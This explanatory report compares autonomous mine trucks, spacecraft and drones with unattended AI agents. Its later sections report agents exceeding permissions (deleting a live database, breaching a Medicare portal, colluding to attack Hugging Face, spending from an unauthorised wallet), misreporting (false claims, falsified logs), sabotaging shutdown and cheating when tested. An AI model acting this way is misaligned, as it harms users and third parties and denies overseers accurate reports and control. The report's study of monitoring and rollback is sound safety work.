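| System detected a possible collision course | Not a category | 271 |
| Contact with a machine, structure, road divider or dumped material | 373 | 82 |
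| Injury to someone in, on or working on a truck | 233 | 6 |

Three quarters of the driverless incidents belong to two types that appear in the data only because the driverless system records them. Contact with solid objects is a fairer comparison, and driverless trucks had 78% less of it, although some contacts may have been recorded as lane departures. This is close to BHP's claim of 75% fewer collisions, but BHP compared Jimblebar with other mines. Most of the contacts involving trucks with drivers were excavators striking the trucks during loading, so they reflect the truck's position and the excavator operator's skill more than driving on the road.

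So the average of 866 and BHP's 75% can both be right. The trucks hit things much less often, but the system reports many events, few of which end in contact.

Rio Tinto's figures show a tenfold difference, but they cannot be combined with those from Jimblebar. Jimblebar recorded 271 possible collision courses per million hours, and Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses, a thousand times fewer. The two companies' trucks do not differ that much, so Rio Tinto evidently counts only much more serious events, and nobody else can repeat the count without its definition. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also point out that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so the comparison is partly between countries with different roads, rules and reporting habits.

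Reporting can distort these comparisons in either direction. A near miss between two driven vehicles may go unrecorded unless a driver admits to it, whereas a driverless truck keeps a record, which makes driverless mines look worse. But when Pascoe first searched the Jimblebar database for health and safety incidents, some known truck incidents were missing. Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless-truck incidents under "financial" impact. With nobody in the cab, a collision between two trucks can seem to be only a repair expense. A company that counted only its safety incidents would then report an improvement that came partly from how staff had classified them.

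The incident rate per hour of truck driving can also fall without any drop in the number of incidents, because driverless trucks work through shift changes and meal breaks and so run for more hours a year. A truck that has six incidents in 5,000 hours has a rate of 1,200 per million hours. If it runs for 6,000 hours and still has six, the rate drops to 1,000. This rate is a poor measure of the danger to a grader driver. A better one would be collisions and near misses per hour that crewed vehicles spend among the trucks, but neither company's published comparison includes it.

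BHP also reported that events that could have killed someone fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore business between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. It credited technology and automation in general, including an anti-collision programme for other vehicles, so the figure doesn't show how much the driverless trucks contributed.

### Taking people out of the truck

The strongest safety result at Jimblebar comes from removing the drivers rather than from how well the trucks drive. When people drove the trucks, 136 incidents injured someone in or on a truck, mostly in the back, shoulder or neck. The causes were heavy loads dropping into the tray, rough roads and long hours in the seat. With driverless trucks, there were three injuries in the corresponding category. One technician hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was hurt when a truck braked suddenly during a test, and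 a third put a hand into a rotating lidar unit that looked still. This count covers only people attending to a truck, so it appears to leave out the water cart driver hurt in 2014.

Driving a haul truck can also be fatal. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck accidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. More recent deaths have been reported in the United States by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Its *August 25, 2025 Fatality* (2025) and *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025) each describe a truck that went over the bank at the edge of a road and into a flooded pit. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) reports that a miner died on 6 July 2026 when the haul truck they were operating collided with another. All three victims were driving, whereas a driverless truck that went over the same bank would have no driver to drown.

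None of the truck incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe killed anyone, but their regulator data cover only one state and end in 2021. Komatsu's *AHS and Safety*, a sponsored article, claims that there have been no injuries "related to autonomous haul trucks" since 2008. If the claim covers every manufacturer's trucks, the water cart driver's injury disproves it. If it covers only Komatsu's, it comes from the company that sells them, and people could disagree about which injuries count as "related".

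The number of driverless trucks has kept growing. In the presentation *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, McNinch, a US government mining engineer, puts it at more than 2,000 worldwide, about 3.5% of all haul trucks in use. MINE Magazine reports that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara are now driverless, and that the Roy Hill mine finished converting its entire fleet of 78 in late 2025.

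Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, had announced its own rollout in July 2025, with 33 driverless trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine. The following month, its union warned of a "huge risk" to workers. According to *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, the union said that a truck had collided with a mechanical shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned a week earlier. It did not report any injuries.

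BHP, which operates the mine, replied that one of the two incidents had happened in March. It said that it was still investigating the collision with the shovel, that nobody had been exposed in it, and that it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. The union, which has often been in dispute with BHP, had a reason to stress the danger, and BHP had just announced the system's completion. But BHP's claim that nobody was exposed is puzzling, because mining shovels normally have an operator in the cab, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick saw no sign in 2023 that driverless ones were coming soon. Either the shovel was empty, or BHP does not regard a person inside a large machine as exposed. The union's leader, Patricio Tapia, also pointed out that people still maintain the roads the trucks use.

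Some mines keep people and driverless machines apart. Pitts reports in the trade publication Skillings that Freeport's Bagdad mine in Arizona had 33 driverless trucks running by August 2025, while seven trucks with drivers worked in a separate area. Underground mines usually go further and close off the whole zone where driverless loaders work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from those loaders and think the separation is probably part of the reason. The separation reduces production time, because nobody can pass through the zone to do other work, and it depends on knowing that the zone is empty. Staff have sometimes started the machines while people were still working at another rock face inside the zone.

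## What is known about AI agents working unattended

Most of what is known about AI agents at work comes from the companies that build them. These companies hold the logs, choose what to measure and usually decide which failures to publish. Mining companies have similar control over their figures, but Western Australia requires them to report certain incidents to a regulator. The agents' record is also much shorter, since the best measurements of their use go back only to the second half of 2025.

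### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the most detailed measurements. Most of them come from Claude Code, a tool in which the company's language model writes and runs software for a user. The researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed. Only the longest turns have grown. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42. Someone who starts 50 turns a day would have a turn that long about once every 20 working days.

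The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so the company thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what agents can do, whether or not people let them do it. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. A METR report from May 2026, summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half.

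The uncertainty is large partly because, as METR (2026) noted in January, even its enlarged test set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Some of the successes are also doubtful, because on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring had passed. METR lacks the capacity to test every new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

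Neither measure shows how much of an agent's work is unattended. A person may watch all of a 40-minute turn, and an agent can delete a database in a 45-second one. Whether a person can approve or reject an action before it takes effect matters more than either measure.

### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop paying close attention. Bainbridge described much the same problem in control rooms, although the operators there did not have to approve each action.

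Users let the agent approve all its own actions more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions do so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

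That is plausible, but users interrupt only when they notice something, so the data can't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed. Most of the reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting are also fairly mundane. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving every step takes the most effort.

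Claude classified these actions, and checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower. Even if irreversible actions are rare, at least one can become likely over a long task. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and spread evenly, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). In reality, irreversible actions cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers.

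The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, where a user has started the work and may be watching. They leave out the very large number of runs in which AI companies train and test their own agents without a user. Two of the three incidents below happened in such runs.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which provides programming tools online. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

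Lemkin, who was posting daily about the project on X, discovered the loss while working with the agent, apparently within a day. The agent told him that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

The data were recoverable, but Lemkin could have lost them permanently if he had believed the agent's false statement and given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. This separation protects the live data even if the agent repeats the mistake.

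### The Medicare portal

The second incident took far longer to come to light. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Then it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

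Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
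| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach as it happened. The security team found it later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the agency 29 days after that, using an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

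The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, or that it deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But if the agent had done serious damage, the people responsible for the portal would have had no warning from OpenAI for almost three months.

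### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It turned off the safeguards that normally prevent such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat.

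OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 3.5% of the agents joined the attack.

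When the incident became public, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into another company's systems to get the test's solutions. METR later analysed about 1,300 records of individual runs and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They could already produce answers that would pass, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, and they were looking for a way around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included one.

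Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models. According to OpenAI, the intruders also downloaded four private collections of code. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. A failed attempt sets an agent back very little, so it can keep trying until something works.

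Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine warnings. Staff had contained the attack by about 13 July, two days after its most serious phase began, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then realised its own agents had carried out the attack.

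OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June about agents in an earlier run of the same test. Staff found that the agents were passing messages through an internal system, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. That system broke down on 4 July, and staff then found that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The new attack began the next day.

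In June the monitoring worked and people saw the warning, but they misjudged how serious it was. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' message board meant. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so the incident is weaker evidence about the agents its customers use.

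### Why 19 cases give no rate

OpenAI began regularly publishing cases of misalignment only after outsiders had found one. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said the field had no standard for when and how to report such incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework with six cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

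A month later the list had 19 cases, from January to 6 October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent paid for something on 26 June with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

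In both cases the agent expressed doubts in its written reasoning about whether the action was ethical or permitted, then went ahead. A monitor reading that text might have raised an alarm at the time. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all such training and testing runs and blocked live internet access during them.

An air accident rate is the number of accidents divided by hours flown. A similar rate for OpenAI's agents would require a complete count of cases and a count of the runs in which a case could have happened. The company's only public indication of the number of runs is the word "billions". The table uses two billion and adds two assumptions chosen only for illustration.

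| Assumption | Cases | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run counts, and the list is complete | 19 | 2 billion | 1 in 105 million |
| Only 1% of runs gave an agent a chance to do this kind of harm | 19 | 20 million | 1 in 1.05 million |
| The company also found only a tenth of the cases | 190 | 20 million | 1 in 105,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is most accurate. Chance adds far less uncertainty. If the 19 cases were a complete count of independent events, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11 to 30.

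It also isn't clear what to count. An attack by 700 agents could be counted as one case or 700. If each agent counts as a case, the share in the Hugging Face test could be as high as 1 in 29. Runs last from a few seconds to several days, so counting hours might be more useful than counting runs.

The 19 cases don't even show clearly whether things improved over the summer. Most date from May or June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of the four June cases added in October until August or September. With delays that long, cases from late summer might not have reached the list by mid-October.

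Other companies' figures don't fill the gap. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If that average holds for the people in the sample, they alone use it for 4.7 million hours a week, more than twice the Predator fleet's lifetime flight hours. Those hours include time the user spends reading and typing, and Anthropic has not published a matching count of accidents.

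There is no agreed scale of severity either. OpenAI applied its own label, "critical", to two of the four cases it added in October. The Air Force's cost threshold is crude, but outsiders can check it. The Medicare breach would probably fall below a cost threshold, even though it led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law.

### Who investigates

Some laws, such as California's SB 53, require AI developers to report the most serious incidents to the authorities, but companies decide whether to publish most cases like these. Outside researchers could reconstruct the wiki episode from the site's edit history, but they have needed a company's invitation to see its internal records. For the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but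 accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

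The three investigators had far too much evidence to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the log. Investigators have to check that such a log is genuine before relying on it.

Outside evaluators gained more regular access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

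## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

The most serious objection to using these machines as precedents is that people supervised all of them. Spacecraft have expert teams on the ground, the early drones had pilots, and each fleet of driverless trucks has a controller. Designers built the onboard protection to rely on those people. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), the main purpose of a spacecraft's protection outside critical events is to put the craft into a safe state in which it can still receive commands. *Space AI* (2025) recommends a similar division of labour, in which software handles the common, well-understood faults and people on the ground handle the ambiguous ones. On this view, the records are evidence of how well machines protect themselves until an expert steps in, but provide little evidence of how well they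 work without supervision.

But supervision made no difference when harm could occur before a person could take over, and that happened with all three kinds of machine. Perseverance was on the Martian surface before news of its descent reached Earth. The Predator B at Nogales flew on for about 15 minutes after its crew cut the link. A haul truck slid down a wet ramp for nine seconds. AI agents can also do harm before a person can take over. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that one agent did so in nine seconds. Another allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

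The objection is still partly right. The older machines mostly ran unattended for seconds or hours, engineers had often planned what the machines would do in that time, and people examined them afterwards. Their records are therefore little help in judging what happens when nobody checks a machine's work for a long time. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal is closer to that situation, since OpenAI did not document the breach until 54 days later.

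The people who built and ran the older machines also had less choice about supervision. Nobody can shorten the radio delay to Mars, so engineers had to make a spacecraft's onboard protection good enough to work without immediate help from Earth. A company can make an AI agent wait for approval before a risky action. If it lets the agent work unattended, it usually does so to save time or labour, and it can reverse that decision for particular actions.

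### Eight properties side by side

| Property | Spacecraft, drones and mine trucks | AI agents | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | A fixed set of commands or movements | Whatever the agent's tools and permissions allow | Only if permissions are narrow |
| Listing faults in advance | Practical for parts, harder for interactions | Hard, because many faults are bad decisions | Partly |
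| Safe state | Usually exists, but not during a landing or an engine burn | Depends on the task and how far it has got | Yes, task by task |
| Who detects the fault | Monitors with thresholds, then people | Often nobody, even with the evidence in the log | Weakly |
| Test coverage | Tests miss rare errors | The same test can pass once and fail the next time | Partly |
| Shared flaws among copies | Every unit runs the same software | Every copy runs the same model, and the checker may too | Yes |
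| Who enters the working area | Mines control entry, imperfectly | People, programs and other agents share the same systems | Only in an isolated environment |
| Reporting | Official bodies investigate serious accidents | Developers decide in most cases | No |

### What an agent can do and how it goes wrong

The software on Earth Observing-1 is probably the closest of the older systems to an AI agent. Specialists could list the ways it might damage the satellite because they knew which commands it would issue. Tran and colleagues also had the software write commands for past requests and compared them with what operators had actually sent. Any large difference could mean the developers had overlooked a constraint. Nobody can list the ways a coding agent with full access to a company's servers might damage them, because it can write new programs and because a delete command that is right in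 a test folder may be disastrous in a live one.

A company can make its agent more like the satellite's agent by taking permissions away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "least privilege" first among its ten principles for managing agents, meaning that an agent gets only the access its task requires. If an agent can only read one database and copy rows from it, engineers can go through its possible actions one at a time.

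It is harder to list an AI agent's possible faults than its possible actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional hazard analysis works best when failures come from broken parts, behaviour is mostly deterministic and programmers have fixed the objectives. AI systems may meet none of these conditions, so the paper adapts the STPA method from safety-critical industries. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Then they map who or what controls each part of the system and look for actions that would be unsafe even if every part worked as designed.

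The older machines also needed this kind of analysis. Every component had worked as intended when a recovered haul truck collided with a passing one in October 2018.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Most were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a two-hour job, a typical error would happen after about 22 minutes and stay hidden for another 80. That delay counts as detection time, so it lengthens the takeover time even for someone watching closely.

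### Who notices

In 72% of those 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of these cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. Hitomi similarly rejected correct star tracker data, but because of a software rule that engineers could find and change.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. No single step looked like a malfunction, so a threshold monitor like those used on spacecraft would have had little to detect. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, warned in 2018 that comparing measurements with known limits would start to fail as autonomous systems changed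 their own behaviour or compensated for internal faults.

The study is limited because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation and the sample contains only failures, mostly on research questions. It shows how errors can go unnoticed but not how often agents make them.

A checker for an agent has to compare the agent's assumptions with the facts. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) propose this for process plants in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. A language model suggests how to recover from a fault, and a separate program tests each suggestion against rules or a simulation before the plant acts on it. Such checking is easier in a plant than in an office because engineers already have equations for pressure and temperature.

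### What a passed test is worth

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed measures from aviation, nuclear power and other industries and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

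C = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 passed thousands of test runs before it got stuck in flight, but the error occurred only with very precise timing. An AI agent's results on the same task can vary much more often. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task safely will pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

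AI agents are much easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas the Remote Agent's team had little time on realistic testbeds. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so aviation must also analyse the design. A million copies of an agent could run for three billion hours in about four months. But the result would be useful only if the tests resembled real use and the developer did not replace the model in the meantime.

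### Copies, neighbours and reports

Predator drones all ran much the same software, but the fleet's 117 losses were spread over more than two decades because a worn part or a bad landing usually affects only one aircraft. Copies of an AI agent can share a flaw and also communicate with each other, as the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did. However, only a small share of the copies joined the attack, so they are less uniform than identical flight computers.

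The shared flaw matters more when one copy of a model checks another. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that extra checks reduce risk mainly when their errors are unrelated. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 5% of its tasks and a checker whose errors are independent misses 10% of those mistakes, 0.5% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. If the checker is the same model and misses 80% of the agent's mistakes, the figure is 4%, close to the 5% with no checker.

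Mines try to control who enters the area where driverless machines work, but an agent usually shares its working area with employees, other programs and sometimes strangers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, describes a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The Global Hawk that obeyed a self-destruct signal from another test range had much the same weakness.

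*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes giving each agent its own closed environment, or sandbox, inside a larger one. These sandboxes resemble the closed zones of underground mines, but strict containment of a single agent may not be fully achievable, according to the paper. Agents can also leave their working area, as the one in the Medicare portal did, whereas a haul truck leaves its area only if it slides off the road.

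The public AI Incident Database partly fills the reporting role of an accident board. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 of its entries. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 entries left after screening, nobody stopped the system. The database depends on harm becoming public, so it can't provide an accident rate.

### An agent stopped halfway through moving a database

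Suppose a shop asks an agent to move a million customer records to a new server. The agent makes a backup at 9 a.m., pays the new hosting company $5,000 and schedules the old server's deletion for midnight. Then, one batch at a time, it copies records to the new server, deletes them from the old one and emails those customers to say their accounts have moved. At noon, with 60% of the records moved, someone notices a mistake and stops the agent. The shop's website still uses the old server.

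| What the agent has done | State after the stop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved 600,000 records | The website can't find those customers | Copy the records back |
| Started another batch | Some records are on both servers | Compare the servers and remove duplicates |
| Scheduled the deletion | The remaining 400,000 records disappear at midnight | Cancel it in time |
| Sent 600,000 emails | Customers have wrong information | Send a correction |
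| Paid $5,000 | The hosting company has the money | Ask for a refund |

The stop did not put the shop into a safe state. It left a new deadline, because the deletion will go ahead unless somebody remembers it. Perez argues more generally that a halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

Restoring the 9 a.m. backup would bring back all the records, but it would lose three hours of new orders and would not recall the emails or reverse the payment. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes a system for repairing AI-generated workflows, therefore pairs any return to an earlier checkpoint with separate steps to deal with effects outside the system. Backups may also recover only part of the data. This happened in July 2026 after an agent mistook a live database for the test one, according to Antipov's *«База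 данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). In October, an unsupervised agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes between actions that software can reverse, actions that people can only compensate for (such as sending a mistaken message, then a cancellation), and actions that are final (such as completing a financial settlement). Before a user rolls back a task, the paper's interface marks the effects it cannot fix automatically. Emailing a customer's private details to someone would be final, since a correction cannot make the recipient forget them.

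Since 1987, database engineers have had a method for long jobs, the *saga*. They split the job into small steps and write a compensating step for each. If something fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), some recent systems adapt this method to AI agents. *POLAR* instead proposes working out the recovery steps in advance, so that people can inspect them before they approve an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent should need explicit permission for any action without a compensating step. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), or about 6%, offered any way to roll back.

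Restarting the agent can make it repeat an action, such as a payment. A conventional payment program can attach a unique key to each request so that the bank ignores repeats. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes its request afresh, so the second version may differ from the first and the key may not match. They also estimate that restoring the agent to its condition before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

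The agent could avoid most of the trouble by copying all the records first, deleting nothing, keeping the two servers in sync and letting someone check the result. It would then switch the website over in one short operation and send the emails only after that. If someone stopped it before the switch, the shop would still work. This plan would shorten the dangerous period from hours to perhaps a few seconds.

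Stopping an agent also requires a procedure. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts an interruption as safe if the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels anything in its queue, saves its position and waits for clearance before resuming. The two haul trucks that drove off as workers were boarding them had resumed without clearance.

### A spacecraft stopped during orbit insertion

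A spacecraft entering orbit can't rearrange its work like this. In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki began a 12-minute engine burn to enter orbit around Venus. It needed at least 9 minutes 20 seconds, according to a press report quoted in The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update, a day after the failure to enter orbit*. A later timeline in The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update* shows what happened instead:

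| Time after ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–152 seconds | Fuel pressure and acceleration slowly fall |
| 152 seconds | Acceleration drops sharply and the craft swings by 42 degrees |
| 158 seconds | An emergency response closes a propellant valve and stops the engine |
| 375 seconds | The craft enters its safe mode |

The engine had run for 28% of the minimum time needed to enter orbit. Clark (2010) reported in *Japanese spacecraft fails to enter orbit around Venus* that controllers regained contact after more than 90 minutes and found the probe in safe mode. By then it had passed Venus and was orbiting the Sun.

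Early accounts, such as Scientific American's *False dawn for Japan's Venus mission*, reported that safe mode had shut off the probe's engine, but in the later timeline the engine stopped more than three minutes before safe mode began. The engine was already failing, so a rule to keep it firing might have damaged the craft further. Cassini's burn at Saturn had to last about 96 minutes, according to Spaceflight Now, but Cassini had a better option if its engine failed because it carried a spare.

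Akatsuki's equipment survived when its engine burn stopped, but the probe and Venus kept moving, so it missed its chance to enter orbit. If an agent stops partway through moving a database, the data stays as it is except for changes from new orders and scheduled jobs. Many of an agent's tasks could therefore have a better safe state than an engine burn, if someone designs them that way. But Akatsuki could try again, and it entered orbit around Venus in December 2015 using its remaining thrusters, whereas an agent can't take back a leaked message.

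### Aims that nobody intended

Hitomi failed because of wrong data, the truck at Jimblebar followed a road that existed only in its model of the mine, and a Reaper crashed because of a worn wire. In all three cases, the machine was still serving the purpose its designers had given it. An AI agent's aims, however, come partly from training, and its developers cannot identify them by reading its code. The agent may pursue something its operators did not intend, or behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

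Evidence of both problems grew in 2026. According to Perez, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

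Perez argues that the precedent fails here because AI agents can themselves resist control. Regulators have always faced resistance from people, but not from the machines themselves. Volkswagen's managers and engineers, for example, rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. A train is hard to stop only because of its momentum, but a capable AI agent can work out how people plan to stop it and act to prevent that. Perez cites a set of experiments with more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most models became more likely to resist when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over a user's message.

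If an agent could tell when it was being tested, the statistics that engineers use for older machines would also become unreliable. Normally, 3,000 trouble-free tests rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. If an agent recognises 90% of those tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 300 are informative, and they rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the results show nothing about its behaviour in use. Even good reliability scores would not be enough reason to trust an agent, because, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, it can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user does not share.

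There is also a good case that engineering limits still help. Perez argues that a model that resists shutdown only produces output, which an ordinary program has to carry out. Whoever controls that program can cancel a password or cut a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter. *GURU* (2026) reports that civil aviation guidance and spacecraft research have converged on a similar arrangement, in which an independently designed monitor enforces hard limits on a learned component.

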